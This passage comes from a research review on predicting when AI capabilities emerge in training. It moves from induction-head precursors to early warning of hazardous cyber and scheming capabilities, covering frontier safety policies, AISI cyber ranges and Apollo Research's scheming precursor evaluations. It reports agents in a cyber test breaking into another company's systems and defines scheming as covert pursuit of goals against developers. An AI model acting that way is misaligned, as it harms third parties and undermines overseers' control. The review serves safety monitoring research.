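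Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the copying skill, so a fixed warning time doesn't work across training settings. Across 80 runs, however, the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe then fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it at a new learning rate. The skill appeared within that range in all five runs. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict copying between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

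In public models, the previous-token head also appeared before the ability to copy, but the checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead time precisely. Pythia models had the head at about 1.07 billion tokens and could copy by the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. One OLMo 2 model had the head at 1 billion tokens and could copy at the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used the same precursor to predict when induction would appear in public models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Dong fitted a formula to five Pythia models and applied it unchanged to six other models, with a median error of 5%. The error ranged from 4.4% to 13% depending on the threshold Dong chose, and was 42.5% in a check that used randomly chosen heads. But the Pythia models that Howe tested all learned to copy at the same checkpoint, so one could also predict when a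 new Pythia model will learn to copy by assuming it will match the others. The precursor is useful to the extent that it predicts more accurately than this assumption does.

Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Induction is an unusually favourable case because researchers know both attention heads involved and why one needs the other.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

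A forecaster who doesn't know the mechanism behind a skill can instead fine-tune a weak model on that skill and see how quickly it learns. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this method to predict when later models would succeed with only a few examples in the prompt. Like the interventions of Park and colleagues, the method tests what a model is close to being able to do. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and Snell and colleagues leave open whether it reveals an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one.

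They assume that performance stays flat until the pretraining loss L falls to some level E, then improves in a straight line:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

Fine-tuned models start to improve at a higher loss, meaning earlier in pretraining, and more fine-tuning data moves E further in that direction. With D examples,

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Continuing this curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt gives the forecast. Suppose that models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.2, and those fine-tuned on 500 at 2.1. If α is 1, a model with five examples in its prompt should start to improve at a loss of about 1.88.

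Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B, which scored near chance on four benchmarks, and compared its forecasts with the results of the 7B and 13B models. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the correct loss. They repeated the fit without the most advanced checkpoints to find out how early they could have made the forecast.

| Benchmark | Compute needed for the skill, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
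|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If a model's size stays fixed, a factor of 4.3 means forecasting 23% of the way to the skill. The limits are less sharp than the table suggests, since one GSM8K forecast narrowly failed even though it was made between two successful ones. The team also correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

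For a harder test, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Llama 2 has no model that large, so the forecast has not been tested. They also point out that OpenAI had predicted performance with 1,000 times more compute, but only for skills that smaller models already had to some degree.

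The table compares what each method needs and how much warning it gave.

| Signal | What one needs to know in advance | Measured lead time | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a concept (Park and colleagues) | The concept and how to strengthen it | About 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts worked, when they did | Small image generators |
| Crosscoder features (Ge and colleagues) | Which features matter for the skill | None measured | Pythia 6.9B |
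| Features of the final checkpoint (Sawmya and colleagues) | The finished model | None measured | Pythia 12B |
| Components that preserve predictions (Bernas and colleagues) | A set of predictions to preserve | None measured | OLMo 1B |
| RankMe (Billa) | Example inputs for each task | About 700 steps in the smallest network, no consistent lead in Pythia | Pythia 2.8B |
| Bifurcation ratio (*Feature Lottery?*) | Nothing about the task | About 8,900 steps, but it also appeared in runs that never grokked | One-layer transformer for grokking |
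| Previous-token head (Howe) | The mechanism of the skill | 975 steps, or about 15% of training | Two layers for the lead time, about 1 billion parameters for the order |
| Previous-token head (Dong) | The mechanism, and dates from earlier models | Date predicted to within 5% (median) before the skill appeared | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Labelled examples of the skill | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | OpenLLaMA 13B, with an unchecked forecast from Llama 2 70B |

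## Early warning of hazardous capabilities

Howe's alarm for copying worked because researchers knew how the skill is built and could repeat a small training run dozens of times. Someone watching for a hazardous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, usually has neither advantage. Still, researchers and companies have proposed several kinds of early warning, and we can check some of them against what happened in 2026.

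### Proposals for early warning

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes dividing a dangerous capability into precursory capabilities, each of which would serve as an early warning. It sorts the precursors into zones by how close they are to a red line, the dangerous capability itself, and links the zones to what a developer should tell others before releasing a model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six possible tripwires, which are future capabilities that developers could prepare for and make commitments about in advance. The zones are useful only if models pass through them in sequence, whereas a tripwire can work whatever order skills arrive in, as long as someone tests for it.

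Researchers in developmental interpretability study how a network's internal structure forms during training, partly in the hope of detecting changes before they show in behaviour. One of the field's central measures, the local learning coefficient, never changed before behaviour did in the smallest network that Billa tested.

A related idea comes from physics and ecology, where some systems fluctuate more, and in a more coordinated way, shortly before they change abruptly. To look for this in a network, one records the loss on each of a fixed set of examples over a stretch of training and computes how the losses vary together. The result is a covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure the size of each independent pattern of fluctuation. The number of patterns that matter is roughly

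(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If the four eigenvalues are all 2.5, this number is 4, and the losses fluctuate in four unrelated ways. If they are 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.06, and the losses on nearly all the examples move together. A new skill should affect many examples at once, so their losses may begin to move together before the average loss falls.

The method takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the algorithm the network will learn. But the theory behind it implies that some transitions give no warning, because a system can jump from one stable state to another without the first becoming less stable. Someone also has to choose the examples, and the method would miss any skill that none of them exercises. So far its proponents have tried it on transitions they already knew about, such as grokking and the formation of induction heads, which doesn't show how often it would raise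 a false alarm in a large training run.

### What the safety policies require

Most large developers now publish a policy for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The common elements include measures to protect the model's weights from theft and capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

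Companies often revise their policies on when to test models for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 versions, the timing depended on computation, elapsed time and scores. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. It also called for an informal forecast of whether results would improve before the next round. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used early-warning tests with alert thresholds to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign are expected to define trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life and estimate when they will reach a higher tier of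 risk.

None of these rules depends on the order in which models learn skills. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, comes closer because it has pre-hazard thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities. It assumes that a model will pass the pre-hazard thresholds first, but its details are mostly placeholders and don't come from measured training runs.

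OpenAI applied such a policy to GPT-6 Astra while the model was still in development. Its framework rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out this level. OpenAI paused work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

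OpenAI reached this judgement by testing for the dangerous skills directly, with benchmarks and expert assessments, rather than inferring them from simpler skills that had appeared earlier.

### When a component is missing

One conclusion a monitor can draw from tests of simpler skills is that a model can't yet have the hazardous capability because it lacks a component skill. This is valid only if the test reliably detects that skill and the capability is impossible without it.

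The evidence on the first condition is not encouraging. In the study by Liu, Sun and colleagues, 22 of 76 composite skills emerged before at least one of their supposed components. A Go program beat top professionals while it was still visibly weak at ladders, a tactic beginners learn early. People tend to choose components by thinking about how a person would do the task, but a network may do it differently.

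Even a small number of exceptions weakens the inference considerably. Suppose one checkpoint in five has the hazardous capability, and 80% of the checkpoints without it fail the component test. If no hazardous checkpoint could fail, then a failed test would prove that the hazard was absent. But if 30% of the hazardous checkpoints fail too, the probability of the hazard after a failed test is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 9%.

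The test has cut the risk by more than half, from 20%, but a developer could hardly treat the remaining 9% as safe.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is the most direct check of this approach on a capability people worry about. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developers or users want. In May 2024 Apollo Research built tests for two skills it considered necessary for scheming: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In December it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test, at three difficulty levels set by how many hints the model received.

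If the precursor tests worked as intended, no model below a certain score on them would do well on the scheming tests. Apollo Research tried a hundred pairs of precursor and scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often because the rule was almost trivially true, for example when the scheming threshold was 0.85. Many of the more useful pairs missed models that could scheme. The easy versions of the precursor tests had some predictive value, while the hard versions had none or were misleading. Most of the hard tests required one unexpected insight, such as noticing that a filter was changing the model's own output, and very capable models often scored zero because they did not check.

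The precursor scores also correlated at 0.82 with a general index of model capability, so they may have measured little beyond general ability. That index correlated at only 0.41 with the scheming scores and explained about 17% of their variation.

This was a small study of finished models, and it doesn't show what would happen from one checkpoint to the next. The scheming tests partly measure whether a model is willing to scheme, so a model that failed them may still have had the ability. Other precursors might also predict scheming better. But an experienced team designed these precursor tests for exactly this purpose, and afterwards advised testing for the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

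### When the components are present

The opposite conclusion is that a hazardous capability must be near because a model already has its components. This is useful only if we know how long models usually take to go from having the components to having the full capability.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows how little tests of component skills can reveal. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on individual cyber skills.

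| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

These scores suggest that the older model already had most of what it needed. Yet it failed every attempt to break into the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Skill at avoiding detection can't explain the difference, because the two models were almost equally good at it and the network had no active defenders.

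This may be partly because errors compound over a long attack, as they do in long answers. The table shows the effect for an attack of 32 equally difficult steps.

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6% |
| 94% | 14% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A failed step matters less in a real attack, because the model can retry it or find a way around it. Even so, once models score over 90% on component tests, the tests can barely distinguish a model that almost never completes the chain from one that usually does. A monitor would need longer or harder component tests to tell them apart.

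The most reliable lead times so far are for copying, a simple skill with a known mechanism. For a harder skill, the lead time would probably also vary between seeds.

### How much warning is enough

The average lead time matters less than how often it is too short. Suppose that a precursor appears 15 days before the hazardous capability on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days between runs, and that the developer needs five days to respond. If the lead times are normally distributed, the probability of too little warning is

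Φ((5 − 15) / 10) = Φ(−1) ≈ 16%,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In about 7% of runs the capability would appear before its precursor.

This assumes that the developer notices the precursor at once. In practice, developers test at intervals, and the precursor may appear just after a test. The next table assumes that the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests.

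| Time between tests | Runs with too little warning |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 17% |
| 7 days | 26% |
| 10 days | 32% |
| 20 days | 50% |

With tests every 20 days, a precursor with an average lead of 15 days gives enough warning only half the time. Saving more checkpoints helps only if someone tests them promptly. Tests of long tasks can take days, which count towards the response time.

False alarms make early warning harder. If a developer tests for 20 precursors at each of ten checkpoints, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming the tests are independent. The developer could reduce false alarms by waiting to act until a precursor shows up in two tests in a row. But with tests every ten days, this delays the response by another ten days and raises the share of runs with too little warning from 32% to 68%.

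The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive the response is. If one alarm in five is correct, pausing training is justified whenever the harm it would prevent is more than five times the harm the pause would cause. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable if the first response is less disruptive, such as running better tests or restricting access to the model.

Five days is also optimistic if the response means building new safeguards. After agents taking a cyber test broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and it held back some larger runs for longer. In the invented example, a 14-day response would come too late in 46% of runs, even with continuous testing. But if the developer stops training as soon as the alarm sounds, the model won't acquire the capability while the safeguards are being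 built, so the lead time has to cover only the decision to stop. In August OpenAI announced its restrictions the day after it decided it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks, yet its release led to no catastrophe. That outcome would make a forecast of catastrophe a false alarm, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacked a hazardous capability, because safeguards, better defences or a lack of interested attackers could each have prevented harm. Researchers should judge a precursor by testing whether the capability followed.

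### What the cyber ranges showed in advance

AISI's tests are a good way to check whether easier tasks or partial success gave warning of a hazardous capability. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The table combines results from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The budget is the number of tokens a model could use in one attempt.

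| Model | Budget | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Counting partial steps clearly showed models getting further for a year and a half before one completed the range, while a count of complete attacks would have stayed at zero throughout. But the partial steps did not predict the date of completion well. At the smaller budget, the average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months. A forecaster who extended that line in February 2026 would have expected the average to reach 32 steps in about 2030, but a model completed the range in April 2026.

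The forecaster would have overlooked that the first complete attacks used ten times as many tokens, and that a model can succeed occasionally without averaging 32 steps. The best single run was a better sign than the average, since it had already reached step 22 by February. It is also more relevant to security, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

A coarse measure of partial progress can also hide improvement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures progress by grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones, so a model that improved between two milestones would show no change. A stall also doesn't show which ability a model lacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked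 a particular cyber skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Mythos Preview at first failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. This is the closest these tests come to tracking a capability during one model's development. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The first completion of the Cooling Tower range is more informative, and testing only new releases would have missed it.

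GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, which has stronger security than the earlier ranges and no route that its designers deliberately left open. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. GPT-6 Astra then solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

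The numbers are small, but the jump is too large to be luck. Eleven successes out of 11 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had ten attempts, as models often did on the earlier range, ten failures would be compatible with a rate of up to 26%. Even at these limits, the success rate roughly tripled between the two models. Sol may still have been closer to succeeding than its lack of successes suggests, and more attempts or a record of its partial progress would have shown whether it was.

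The conditions also favoured the models. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test measured what they could do in that network, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions.

Success on the easier range did give some warning. A model first completed The Last Ones about seven months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, and AISI responded by building harder ranges. But AISI had also cautioned in April that success on a weakly defended network did not show whether a model could attack a well-defended one. Nobody had measured the time between the two, so the first success couldn't be used to predict when the second would happen. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected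 Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

Trends in shorter tasks were no more precise. AISI measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. If a hazard required tasks eight times as long, the first estimate would put it 24 months away and the second 14. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They also succeeded so often on the longest tasks, which take people up to 12 hours, that AISI could no longer measure their limits well.

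The earliest specific warning about GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's own tests in August, about four months before AISI published its results. Direct tests can also disagree. Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reported that the model had broken through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two may have meant different systems, but a developer who relied only on Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

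For everyone other than the developer, the best-supported forecast uses the order in which different models reach a capability. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Once a closed model shows a cyber skill, defenders can expect open models to have it within a similar time, without the same safeguards. AISI describes this gap as preparation time but warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in capability that quickly.

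### Objections to using a learning order

The published learning orders come from simple tasks, such as reversing a translated word, and from open models with at most 13 billion parameters. No one has shown that the order extends to tasks as different as attacking a network. Skill orders agreed better among the larger models than among the smaller ones, which is encouraging, but the models covered only a narrow range of sizes. Developers could run cyber tasks on their own checkpoints in the same way, which would be a good experiment. Until someone does this, developers have no measured order for the capabilities that matter most.

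Another objection is that frontier models acquire much of their skill after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score on the tasks a model attempts. An order measured during pretraining, while models learn to predict text, does not cover this stage. OpenAI evidently considers the stage risky, since it held back some of its larger reinforcement learning runs until they met new safety and security requirements. Developers can test checkpoints during this stage too, but they also choose the tasks, and training on programming before research could produce a different order from training on research first. Similarly, in the AlphaZero experiments, training an early network on a selected set of positions taught it moves that it would otherwise have learned much later.

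Tools, prompts and computing budgets can also change what a model does without further training. On AISI's ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special expertise. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A monitor who tested only with the limit would have recorded that skill later than it appeared. Similarly, testing the Hex network without its search would have missed concepts that the whole program could already use.

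The remedy is to run two kinds of test. One uses a fixed, modest budget so that models can be compared over time, which is how AISI measures its trends. The other is meant to rule out a hazard, so it should use the largest budget and the best tools that an attacker could plausibly have. Even that result will go out of date as tools improve, so a developer may need to retest a model whose weights haven't changed.

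Finally, developers can alter their training data, for example to prevent a hazardous skill. Suppose one model scores 30% on a hacking test, and its successor would score 90% if trained on the full data. The developer removes material about cyberattacks from that data, and the successor scores 80% instead.

In this example, the score still rises by 50 points instead of 60, so a timetable from a model trained on the full data might be only somewhat wrong for one trained on the filtered data. Most of the improvement would have to come from the remaining data or from other changes in training. General programming skill would be a likely source, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program. If so, it would be a better precursor to monitor than knowledge of attacks, though a less specific one, because every developer wants its models to get better at programming.

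Final scores alone wouldn't show whether removing the material had delayed the skill or only lowered the level it reached. To find out, the developer could train one version with the material and one without it, then run the same hacking test on checkpoints from both. A delay would give the developer more time to respond, but a lower final level would not if the skill still appeared at the same point in training.
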